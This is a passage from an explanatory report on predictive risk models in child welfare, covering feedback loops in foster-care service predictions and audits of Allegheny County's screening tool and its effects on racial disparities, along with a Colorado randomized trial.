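Here c is the carry-over, the number of extra services the model predicts for each extra service last year. If c is 1, the model predicts three services for Dana and none for Kim. The agency provides them, next year's records show three and none, and the model makes the same predictions again. If c is below 1, the gap between Dana and Kim shrinks by the same proportion each year.

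| Carry-over (c) | Gap last year | First year of allocation by model | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.40 | 1.92 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Yan and colleagues' figure of about one extra service for each past service matches the top row, where the gap lasts but does not grow. Even in the middle row, the gap would not halve until Kim was 20, and eligibility ends at 21 in many states.

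The table assumes that the agency gives each person the predicted number of services. If it instead gives a limited number of places to the people with the highest scores, any carry-over above zero keeps Dana ahead of Kim, and Kim may never get a place. Allocation by model would also remove much of the chance in the present system. Some young people who received nothing in 2017 received something in 2018, perhaps because a new caseworker noticed them or a programme opened nearby. If an agency followed the predictions strictly, many of these young people would again receive nothing, and past receipt would be an even better predictor in a model trained on the resulting records.

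How much this matters depends on why the same people receive services year after year. One of the three explanations Yan and colleagues offer is that some services come as a package. Young people who receive money for room and board must often keep to a budget and stay in work or education, and help with each of these can count as a further service. Supervised independent living programmes often have to offer their residents the full range of services. Dana's three services may therefore be one programme, in which case the repetition is not a sign of favouritism. But packages probably account for only part of the pattern, because only 8 percent of those aged 18 and over in Okpych's data received help with room and board, and 12 percent had a supervised independent placement.

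Another explanation is that caseworkers or agency rules sort young people, openly or not, into those who should receive services and those who should not. No factor in the federal data clearly separates the two groups, so any such sorting must rest on something else, such as a caseworker's view of who is motivated. This is the most worrying possibility for an agency that wants to use the model, because the model would repeat those judgements without any record of the reasons for them.

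The third explanation is that agencies report services differently. Young people whose agency records even brief conversations as services will appear to receive more help every year than other young people. State officials told GAO that caseworkers put serving young people ahead of entering data, so the records probably miss some services. A 2017 survey that Yan and colleagues cite found that some states ticked several boxes under each type of service, while others ticked very few.

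Under all three explanations, a record of services is a poor guide to need. Young people who have run away are the clearest example. They received fewer services in 2018, most likely because agencies had lost touch with them, so the model predicts fewer for them. An agency that followed it would give less help to people who may need it most. Young people can also turn services down, and officials in California told GAO that some stay away because they do not trust institutions. The model would predict fewer services for them too, and an agency that followed it would offer them less.

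Okpych found that 54.9 percent of young people with a disability or medical condition received a service, compared with 47.8 percent of those without one, a difference that might reflect greater need. But the pattern seems to change with age. Using national data for 2017, Villodas, Lee and colleagues found in *At the intersection of disability and transitioning to adulthood* (2026) that service use rose by ages 18 to 19 and that notable disparities by disability appeared at 20 to 21. A model could reproduce such disparities accurately without any information on whether they match what young people need.

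### When state policy looks like a personal trait

The share of young people in care who receive services varies widely by state. In Okpych's data, 16 percent of states served no more than a quarter of them, and 24 percent served more than three-quarters. Okpych advised caution in comparing individual states, because states define and record services differently.

In the boosted trees, living in Wyoming, South Dakota or Iowa raised the prediction most. Louisiana and Arkansas raised it moderately, and Maine, Vermont and New Hampshire slightly. California and Oregon made little difference, while Virginia, West Virginia and Tennessee lowered it. Yan and colleagues suggest that neighbouring states may copy each other's policies or go through the same economic downturns. But they picked out these clusters from a map and do not report a test of whether neighbours are more alike than expected by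 chance. Nevada and Vermont, on opposite sides of the country, also had similar values.

Funding probably explains some of the differences. States can add as much as they like to their federal Chafee funds. Officials in four of the six states GAO interviewed said most of their funding for these services came from the state. States can also apply for federal money that other states leave unspent. In fiscal year 2023, California raised its federal Chafee funding from $16.6 million to $31.6 million this way.

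A state that offers generous help can even appear to offer little in the federal data. The federal records do not capture services that other sources pay for, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Youth transitioning out of foster care*, a data page it updated in 2025. Illinois, for example, waives tuition at its public colleges for young people in foster care, so a student there may not need a federal voucher, and the database may show no help with education costs.

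A predictive model turns all of this into a score for each person. Two 17-year-old girls might have the same history and needs but live in different states. One state funds many services and records them carefully, and the model predicts three services for the girl who lives there. The other state does neither, and the model predicts one. A national programme that helped the highest scorers first would choose the first girl, although the two differ only in where they live, and would therefore send extra help to the state that already provides more.

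Removing state from the list of factors would not solve this, because last year's count of services is also higher in states that provide or record more. Building a separate model for each state would stop differences between states from affecting the scores, but not differences between counties. In Washington State, 29 percent of eligible young people took part in independent living services in 2015, according to the research division of the state's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS). The share ranged from zero in some counties to just over half in others. A model trained on those records would predict few or no services for young people in counties that had served nobody.

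The Washington figures also run against the national pattern, because larger urban counties there generally served a higher share of young people than rural ones. A national regression with one fixed weight for metropolitan residence would lower the scores of young people in Seattle, even though Washington's records do not show that urban disadvantage. Boosted trees can learn this exception if they have enough cases from Washington, but they would then reproduce the state's own gap, in which rural youth are less likely to be served.

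## Allegheny County's screening score: how it is built and what audits found

Yan and colleagues built their model for research, but hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, have used a predictive risk model since August 2016 to help decide which families to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool was the first automated model of this kind in child protection, and several outside teams have audited it using data from the county. Its first two versions used forms of logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight, so the doubts about its fairness do not depend on the model being as complex as boosted trees.

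### From the call to the score

Pennsylvania officials sort each report into one of two types before the county receives it. County staff must investigate any report of abuse as state law defines it, whatever the score. They can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect and made up 85 percent of the reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied.

A call screener gathers information from the caller and from the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation, mental health and drug treatment, and other services. The screener rates the risk to the children and their immediate safety, then runs the tool. A supervisor reviews the report and the score and makes the final decision. Before 2016, staff could look up the same records but had little guidance on how to weigh them, and reading all the records on everyone named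 in a call could take hours.

For each child, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The developers ranked these estimates for past cases and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups, so a child with a score of 20 has an estimate in the top 5 percent. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, warn that a one-point increase in score does not represent the same increase in risk across the scale. Two children who both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than two children who score 6 and 10.

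The screener sees one result for the whole report, based on the highest score of any child. The American Civil Liberties Union's audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The family's score is 18, even if the caller was worried only about the five-year-old.

Giving each report the highest score of any child named in it makes high scores more common among reports than among children. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of children. If the scores of children in the same family were unrelated, a report naming three children would have a 1 − 0.85³ = 39 percent chance of including at least one of them. Siblings tend to have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller. For the second version of the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the share of reports in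 the high-risk group as 24 percent.

| Result | Rule in 2019 | Default decision | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score above 17, and at least one child aged 16 or under | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides this and records why | 24% |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score below 11, and all children 12 or over | Do not investigate, though staff may | 4% |
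| Neither | All other reports | None | 72% |

Under either protocol, the screener sees a notice without a number. For other reports, the screener sees the score on a bar that runs from green to red. The county later widened the low-risk group to families whose highest score is 12 or lower and whose children are all aged seven or older.

In the developers' test on past investigations, 47.6 percent of the reports that met the high-risk rule led to a child's removal within two years, so slightly more than half of the families it flagged kept their children during that time. The rule caught 53.7 percent of all the reports that ended in removal and would have missed almost half.

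The caseworkers who investigate do not see the score. Ethicists the county hired to review the plan had warned that a high score might lead investigators to look for evidence that confirmed it.

### Why the county chose a simple model

The first version contained two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Staff saw whichever score was higher. The county has changed the method and the records several times since.

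| Version | Method | Target | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from August 2016 | Logistic regression; 71 factors in the removal model | Removal, or a new report | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health, public benefits |
| 2, from November 2018 | LASSO, 126 factors | Removal only | Birth records and the current allegations added; public benefits and most behavioural health factors dropped |

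The county updated version 2 in January 2019 because the available data had changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues date version 3 to July 2019. But in July 2021, when the county sent data to the ACLU, it was using a slightly altered version 2, and the ACLU dates version 3 later. The sources may differ only in what they call each version. Version 3 again includes diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders.

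A logistic regression adds up the weights that apply to a child, as a linear regression does, and converts the total into a probability. If z is the total, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

LASSO does the same but drops weaker factors by penalising large weights. From 451 candidates, it kept 126.

Vaithianathan and colleagues compared LASSO with more complex models on 13,577 test records. LASSO had an AUC of 0.760, a random forest 0.763 and boosted trees 0.758, differences too small to matter. An ordinary logistic regression on all the factors had an AUC of only 0.640. In a 2018 comparison by Chouldechova and colleagues, which did not include LASSO, boosted trees scored 0.80 and a copy of version 1 scored 0.74. The developers chose LASSO partly because staff can check a list of weights more easily than a thousand linked trees when one of the county's databases changes.

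The published accuracy of version 1 was too high because the developers had put some children in the training data and their siblings in the test data. Siblings often have the same outcome, so the test was easier than predicting outcomes for children from new families. The mistake did not change the scores that staff saw, but it made the case for using them look stronger than it was.

### Removal as a proxy for harm

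Chouldechova and colleagues propose the "oracle test," a thought experiment about which objections to the tool would remain if its model predicted every removal perfectly. One would be that caseworkers and a court decide on removals, so a perfect model would reproduce any unwarranted disparity in their decisions, such as the one Baron and colleagues found in Michigan.

The developers chose removal as the target because they considered it a good proxy for severe maltreatment and because hotline staff do not decide on removals, so staff cannot directly make the tool's predictions come true. Another feedback loop remains, because Version 2 counts how often the agency has recently opened a case on the people in the report, and cases normally open after an investigation. If staff investigate a family because of a high score, that family may therefore score higher the next time someone calls.

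The county dropped its other target, whether a child would be reported again, because it was a poor proxy for serious harm. Repeated calls often came from custody disputes. The developers also found that racial disproportion was greatest at the reporting stage, so a model that predicted reports tended to give Black children high scores. They kept removal as a target, which comes later in the process and is more closely linked to serious harm.

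To check that link, they matched the county's reports to visits at the children's hospital that most local families use, whatever their insurance. The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of a visit after a high-risk report with the odds after any other report. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
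| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

This is evidence that the score captures some danger to children and not only the agency's habits. The evidence is weaker for Black children, among whom those with high scores have only 23 percent higher odds of an abusive injury. The cancer row is a further check, because maltreatment does not cause cancer and the ratio should therefore be close to 1. For all children together, it did not differ from 1 by a statistically significant amount. For non-Black children, however, it was 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), which is higher than their ratio for abusive injury. That may be chance, since childhood cancer is rare. If it is not, the score must partly reflect something broader than maltreatment, such as poor health or greater use of the hospital.

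The target also complicates any test for racial bias. A score is well calibrated by race if children with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whatever their race:

P(removal | score, race) = P(removal | score)

Chouldechova and colleagues tested their copy of version 1 on 14,417 records of children the county had investigated. Among those who scored 20, the authorities had removed 50 percent of the Black children and 30 percent of the white children from their homes. A white child with a score of 20 was about as likely to enter care as a Black child with a score of 18.

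If removals are a fair measure of danger, the scores were too high for white children relative to Black children, and the county should raise Black children's scores or lower white children's. If caseworkers and courts remove Black children too readily, part of the 20-point difference is bias in the outcome the model predicts, and the same correction would build that bias into the scores. Removal data alone cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers said they might recalibrate the scores within each racial group, depending on what they learned about the cause of the difference.

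Vaithianathan and colleagues found the same disparity in version 2, under every method they tried. They replied that the high-risk flag was similarly informative for both groups, since flagged Black children were 3.1 times as likely to enter care as unflagged Black children, and the ratio for non-Black children was 3.2. But the ratios can match even when the rates differ. If 45 percent of flagged children and 15 percent of unflagged children enter care in one group, and 30 and 10 percent do in another, the ratio is 3 in both.

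The evidence also has a gap that affects every group. The developers could train the model only on the 45,801 records, out of 82,211, of children whom the county had investigated, because they could not know what an investigation of the others would have led to. But staff use the score to decide whether to investigate. Early checks on children whom staff had screened out, then investigated after another call, suggested that the model worked for them too, though those children are unlikely to be typical of everyone the county screened out.

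### Equal risk and unequal records

Two invented families, the Harts and the Lanes, each have a four-year-old and a single parent who is being treated for depression. Someone has reported each parent for leaving the child alone, and the children are in equal danger. The Harts have Medicaid, which paid for the child's birth and pays for the parent's treatment. The Lanes have private insurance, so the parent's treatment leaves no record in the county's database.

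Version 2 used factors like the ones below, but the weights here are invented.

| Factor | Weight | Harts | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Medicaid paid for the birth | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Parent has a behavioural health record | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Recent treatment on record | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Total (z) | | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Estimated chance of removal | | 27% | 10% |

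If 27 percent corresponds to a score of 18 and 10 percent to a score of 11, the county investigates the Harts by default and leaves the Lanes to the screener's judgement. The weights may accurately describe past cases. Families with these records may have had children removed more often because poverty and illness put children in more danger, because public agencies were already watching them, or both. Whatever the reason, the Harts' score reflects a history that the Lanes share. The Harts may face an investigation that a richer family would avoid, and if both children need protection, the county is more likely to miss the Lanes' child.

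In the county's data, the ACLU found people who were identical on every factor in the model except whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. Those with the record scored up to three points higher. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told the Associated Press that people involved with public systems would score higher than "white middle class folks" (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, said it was considering adding data from private insurers. That would make the records more equal by giving the county medical information about many more families.

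### Design choices as policy

The ACLU carried out its audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit organisation of statisticians. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues obtained the model's weights, records from 2010 to 2014 similar to those used to build version 2, and three months of scores from early 2021. They argue that choices the developers treated as technical were policy decisions. For example, the developers selected the factors for version 1 using a cut-off they called "rather arbitrary".

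One such choice was to show a single result for each household. When the auditors scored children individually, Black and non-Black children were about equally common at most scores, though not at 1 or 20. When they applied the household rule, 33 percent of Black households were classified as high-risk, compared with 20 percent of others. Following the county's practice, they counted a household as Black if the data recorded anyone in the report as Black. Black households had more high scores even when the auditors compared households with the same number of children.

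According to the county's documents, the tool scores children other than the alleged victim because staff had to assess every child in a report long before the tool existed, and because the choice of which child to label as the victim is "somewhat arbitrary". These reasons justify scoring all the children, but they don't explain why the screener should see only the highest score when the tool could show one for each child.

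The auditors also examined factors based on whether someone has ever been in a public system. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail has that record permanently, even if the charge did not lead to a conviction.

| Someone in the report has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits (not a factor in version 2) | 97% | 80% |

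To find out how much these factors contributed, Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without them. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing only the juvenile probation data had the same effect, and removing those data along with the behavioural health data and all the "ever" factors lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. In the developers' own test of version 2, the AUC had a margin of error of about 0.012 either way. The developers also accepted small losses of this kind when fitting the model, since they chose the simplest version whose AUC was within one standard error of the best.

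So the county could have dropped these factors with almost no loss of measured accuracy, though the gain in equity would also have been modest. Among reports that named five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Removing the "ever" factors narrowed that gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The remaining factors, such as recent months in jail and earlier reports, carry much of the same information.

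The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), Allegheny County DHS had agreed with its ethics reviewers that forgoing the most accurate way of predicting risk would be ethically questionable. That argument supports using the tool if it is more accurate than staff alone, but it gives little support to including any particular factor when models with and without it are about equally accurate.

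### What the score alone would have recommended

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated what would have happened if the county had followed version 1 without human judgement. They also observed call screeners at work and interviewed them. Shortly before they presented the paper, the county told them that its own analyses used different data and exclusions. They repeated their calculations with new files from the county and published the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

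The new data covered 35,697 children in reports between August 2016 and May 2018 where staff could decide whether to investigate. For the score-alone policy, the researchers assumed the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (15 or more) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
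| Flagged for "mandatory" investigation | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The first two rows are not quite comparable because the county would have investigated about 59 percent of Black and white children under this rule, while staff investigated about 47 percent. Investigating more families could explain part of the wider gap. A stricter cut-off would probably not have closed it, though, because the "mandatory" flag covered only about a quarter of children and the gap was still larger than under staff decisions.

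Dalton did not dispute the team's original figures but told the Associated Press that the scenario was "so removed from the manner in which this tool has been implemented". Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom developed the tool, also call the exercise purely theoretical. Chouldechova and colleagues had written in 2018 that nobody intended the model to replace human decisions. At the time, supervisors were overriding nearly one in four "mandatory" investigations, and decisions followed the screeners' own ratings more closely than the score.

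This reply is correct about how the county uses the tool, and Cheng and colleagues accepted it. Their result still matters because it means fairness in practice depends on staff who are willing to disagree with the score. The county has since made disagreement harder in the highest-risk cases by requiring a written reason. Version 1 is also a poor guide to later versions in one respect. Its displayed score could come from the model that predicted new reports, a target the developers dropped partly because it overrepresented Black children. Whether racial gaps narrowed after the county adopted the tool is a separate question that requires a comparison with earlier decisions.

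One screener described a kind of judgement that may have reduced the gap. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, the screener checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. A model with a fixed weight for ever having been in jail would count that term no matter how long ago it was.

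The repeated analysis reversed one finding. In the original paper, the score alone was accurate for 51.0 percent of children, and staff using the score were accurate for 46.5 percent. With the new data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the score and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. "Accurate" here means matching later outcomes in the system, which screeners told the researchers they were not trying to predict. The county also confirmed in 2022 that staff had sometimes seen the wrong scores for more than two years because of a technical fault, which it said it had since fixed.

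### Disability, the Justice Department and the tool in 2026

In autumn 2022, critics of the tool filed several civil rights complaints with the US Justice Department. According to Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), two people said lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to file, and a third described discussing the tool's design with the same lawyers. They were concerned that the tool might discriminate against parents with disabilities, including mental illness. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, filed one complaint for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

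The county said it had not heard from the department. It defended the disability data as "predictive of the outcomes" and added that parents with disabilities may need extra support. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that such data measure what people cannot change rather than how they behave. Behavioural health records may well predict removal on their own, as the county says, but the ACLU's retrained model predicted it almost as well without them, so the county cannot easily defend their use on grounds of accuracy.

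HRDAG later wrote that the department had become concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The department declined to comment in 2023, and its lawyers' questions are not a finding against the county. No lawsuit, settlement or published conclusion appears to have followed, although the department may have ended its inquiry without announcing it.

Parents have little chance to challenge a score because the county does not tell them what it is. Frank recalled a case in which a judge demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the proceedings. Dalton has also argued that disclosure might discourage people from seeking services. Screeners see the score but not the values of the factors behind it, so they often have to guess why it is high.

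The tool was still in use in late 2026, according to Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the tool as a support for professional judgement and mentions that the county helps other places that are considering similar models. It defines the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years". According to published accounts of the model, however, it predicts court-ordered removal, which depends on decisions by caseworkers and judges as well as on what happens to the child.

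## What happened to racial gaps when workers saw the scores

The ACLU audit and the study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined what Allegheny County's score would recommend by itself. A county deciding whether to adopt a score needs to know how it would change staff decisions, which already differ by race without one. Several studies have compared workers who saw a score with workers who did not. Most found that racial gaps narrowed or stayed about the same, which is the best evidence against the fear that scores widen them.

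### Allegheny County before and after August 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 93,650 referrals the county received between January 2010 and September 2019. Staff had discretion over whether to investigate 79,725 of them, and state law required an investigation of the other 13,925. The researchers put a referral in the Black group if it named at least one Black child, and in the white group if it named at least one white child and no Black children. About half of the discretionary referrals were in the Black group, in a county where 13.5 percent of residents are Black.

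To measure how the racial gap changed, they fitted a regression of this form:

Investigated = a + b₁ × Black + b₂ × After + b₃ × (Black × After) + controls

"Black" is 1 for the Black group and 0 for the white group, and "After" is 1 for referrals made once the tool was in use. The gap before the tool is b₁, the change for white families is b₂, and the change in the gap is b₃. Without controls, b₁ was 10.9 percentage points and b₃ was −3.3 points, so the gap shrank by 31 percent to about 7.6 points. When the researchers compared families with the same score and similar allegations, reporters and children's ages, the gap started at 6.4 points and fell by 3.1 points.

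The gap fell most among families with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from 9.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the county's default of investigating these families caused much of this drop, because it gave screeners less discretion to treat similar families differently.

They also looked at whether the authorities removed a child within three months of the referral. Investigators do not see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. The racial gap in removal rates was 3.7 percentage points without the tool and fell by 1.9 points with it.

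Mandatory investigations serve as a comparison group for removals, because the score did not affect the decision to open them. The table shows the changes implied by the regressions without controls.

| Change after the tool arrived, in percentage points | White group | Black group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary referrals: staff investigated | −0.65 | −3.99 | −3.34 |
| Discretionary referrals: child removed within three months | +0.47 | −1.39 | −1.86 |
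| Mandatory investigations: child removed within three months | +0.49 | +0.28 | −0.22 |

The first row covers 2010 to 2019. The others start in 2015, because the county's earlier records of mandatory investigations no longer exist.

If investigators or judges had become more reluctant to remove Black children for some unrelated reason, the gap should have narrowed among mandatory investigations too, but it narrowed there by only 0.22 points. Subtracting that from the 1.86-point fall leaves 1.64 points that the general trend does not explain. With controls, the estimate is 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier gap. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to practically no change.

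This check is not possible for the gap in investigations because staff investigate every mandatory referral, regardless of year. The 3.3-point estimate therefore depends only on the before-and-after comparison.

### Parallel trends and what else changed

In their before-and-after comparison, Rittenhouse and colleagues assume parallel trends, meaning that investigation rates for Black and white families would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If the gap had already been shrinking by one point a year, it would have narrowed by three points in three years even without the tool. The comparison with mandatory investigations needs only the weaker assumption that anything else changing the removal gap affected discretionary and mandatory referrals equally.

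To check whether the gap was already changing before the tool launched, the researchers estimated it separately for each period and found no consistent trend before 2016. The gap in investigations dropped sharply in the launch year but rebounded in later years, so the 3.3-point narrowing is an average of a larger early effect and a smaller later one. Among families with the highest scores, the narrowing lasted. The quarterly estimates are less clear, partly because the baseline quarter, just before the launch, happened to have an unusually small gap.

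They also write that, as far as they know, the launch did not coincide with other changes to screening. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes several such changes. Before the tool, staff had to visit any household with a child under seven before deciding whether to investigate. The county lowered that age to four, and added required visits for home-schooled children and for families with four uninvestigated referrals in two years. Call screeners, who had mainly gathered information for their supervisors, also began to recommend decisions.

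The change in the age rule could have affected the racial gap on its own, because referrals about Black children more often include young children. Controlling for children's ages does not fully rule this out, since the rule changed how much age mattered at about the time the tool was introduced. But the gap narrowed most among families with the highest scores. The tool and its default explain this more easily than the age rule does, because the rule did not depend on a family's score.

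The summary reports the first of two evaluations that the county commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert's team at Stanford University. The team compared about 31,000 children referred in roughly the 18 months before the county introduced the tool with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The overall share of children investigated did not rise. The racial gap in opened cases narrowed, mostly because investigators opened more cases for white children, while staff investigated slightly fewer Black children. The team found no general fall in repeat referrals among children whom staff had screened out, and a slight rise among those aged four to six, who had lost their compulsory visit.

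The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared the same early period with October 2019 to March 2021, when a later version of the tool was in use. Racial gaps in immediate decisions generally narrowed. Over the following six months, some gaps narrowed and others widened. The evaluators warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other policy changes or the COVID-19 pandemic. The two periods are also more than three years apart.

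The results of these evaluations point in the same direction as those of Rittenhouse and colleagues, but they add less evidence than three separate studies would, because all of them use one county's records and share much of the same "before" period. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners after the tool arrived. The first Stanford evaluation found no increase in consistency among 11 busy screeners, though it could have detected only a very large change. Some of the 29 screeners may have handled as few as 20 calls in one of the periods, and a gap calculated from 20 calls is mostly noise.

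Two of the three researchers on the 2026 paper, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county. They disclose interests in a data consulting company. The Stanford evaluators did not build the tool, but the county paid them. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a replication by people with no stake in the tool would be valuable. Outside researchers can apply to the county for the data.

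### Fewer Black families or more white ones

A gap can close because an agency investigates fewer Black families or because it investigates more white ones. NCCPR (2019), a national advocacy group that opposes predictive analytics in child welfare, objected that Allegheny County was claiming success for "ensnaring more white children" instead of drawing in fewer children of colour. If investigations mostly do harm, closing the gap by investigating more white families is little improvement.

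That objection fits the first Stanford evaluation, in which the gap in opened cases narrowed mainly because staff opened cases for more white children. It fits the figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues less well. In the table above, the share of white families investigated barely changed, while the share of Black families investigated fell by four percentage points. About three-quarters of the narrowing in removals came from a lower rate for Black families. These are raw changes, so they also include the effects of anything else that moved the rates in those years.

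The objection has more force among the highest scorers. The tool raised investigation rates in this group, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think the added investigations disproportionately involved white families whose children were likely to be removed. If the county had been leaving white children in dangerous homes, as Baron, Doyle and colleagues suspected in Michigan, some of these investigations protected children. Otherwise, the county subjected more white families to needless investigations and described the result as fairer.

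### Why later removals are a poor measure of error

To test whether decisions improved, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. A false negative was a case where staff screened out a referral and the authorities removed a child within six months. A false positive was a case where staff investigated a referral and no removal followed in that time. As a second measure of false positives, the researchers counted investigations that confirmed none of the allegations.

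| Share of discretionary referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, child later removed | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, no child removed | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every rate fell for both groups. Among mandatory investigations, both kinds of false positive rose over the same years, so a general trend does not explain the improvement. Among discretionary referrals, however, investigations that led to no removal became more common for families with the highest scores. The researchers argue that the harm from these investigations is probably smaller than the benefit of missing fewer children in danger, and that some of these families may have received useful help.

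But removal is no better a proxy for danger here than it is as the model's target. Suppose staff investigate 100 Black families and 100 white families, and in each group ten children are in serious danger. The authorities remove all 20 of those children, along with five Black children who are safe. By the definition above, there are 90 false positives among the white families and only 85 among the Black families, even though 90 investigations in each group were unnecessary. The five wrongful removals make five needless investigations look correct, so the group the system treated worse appears to have the lower error rate.

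False negatives have a similar problem. A child whose case staff screened out counts as a false negative only if the family comes to the agency's attention again and a court orders a removal. If nobody reports later harm, the decision to screen out counts as correct. If neighbours and teachers report white families less readily, more of the mistakes about white children go uncounted. And when an investigator arranges help that makes removal unnecessary, the investigation counts as a false positive, although it may have worked as intended.

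Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the authorities sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so a fall in measured errors over time is still informative. This is a reasonable defence of comparisons within one racial group before and after 2016. It is weaker if the tool changed the mix of families that investigators met, because wrongful removals may be more common in some kinds of case than in others, and comparing error rates between Black and white families is even riskier.

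Their estimate of unwarranted disparity also depends on later removals. They compared families with the same potential for future maltreatment, defined as whether the child would be placed in foster care within six months if left at home. Because the county did not assign calls to screeners at random, they could only calculate a range. Before the tool, staff were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same potential. Afterwards the gap was 6 to 7 points, so much of the unwarranted disparity remained, and this measure may understate it.

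### A randomized trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided some of these problems by measuring harm from hospital records and randomizing which families' scores workers could see. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county where 92 percent of residents are white. Teams of about six social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which referrals to investigate.

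Vaithianathan and colleagues had built the county's tool, which predicts the same outcome as Allegheny County's and uses the same 20-point scale. It relies mainly on the family's history with the agency and uses no information about the current allegation. During the trial, the software showed teams the scores for some households and hid them for others. If someone reported a household again, its scores stayed shown or hidden as before. The county had no default decision for high scores and did not require teams to look at the scores, but teams wrote the score down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

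Among the 4,681 children in the sample, access to the scores did not change the overall share that teams investigated, which was about 30 percent, but it did seem to reduce harm. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.10. These children had 29 percent fewer visits for injuries, about 0.15 per child compared with 0.21. Visits for cancer and COVID-19, which better screening should not affect, did not differ between the groups.

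In the January 2025 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills also report that inequality in harm fell substantially when workers could see the scores. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others when the scores were hidden, and each of these gaps was about half as large when the scores were visible. Without scores, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. With scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers found no measurable increase in harm as a result. Seeing a low score apparently led teams to reconsider investigations they would otherwise have opened.

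The paper has changed more than once. The January 2025 abstract says without qualification that access to the tool reduced surveillance of Black children. In a February 2026 version, Grimon and Mills lower the estimated fall in injuries from 29 percent to 21 percent and write that access only "suggestively" reduced disparities. They had already withdrawn an earlier finding about how closely investigations followed the scores. That finding came from including 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where workers did not use the tool.

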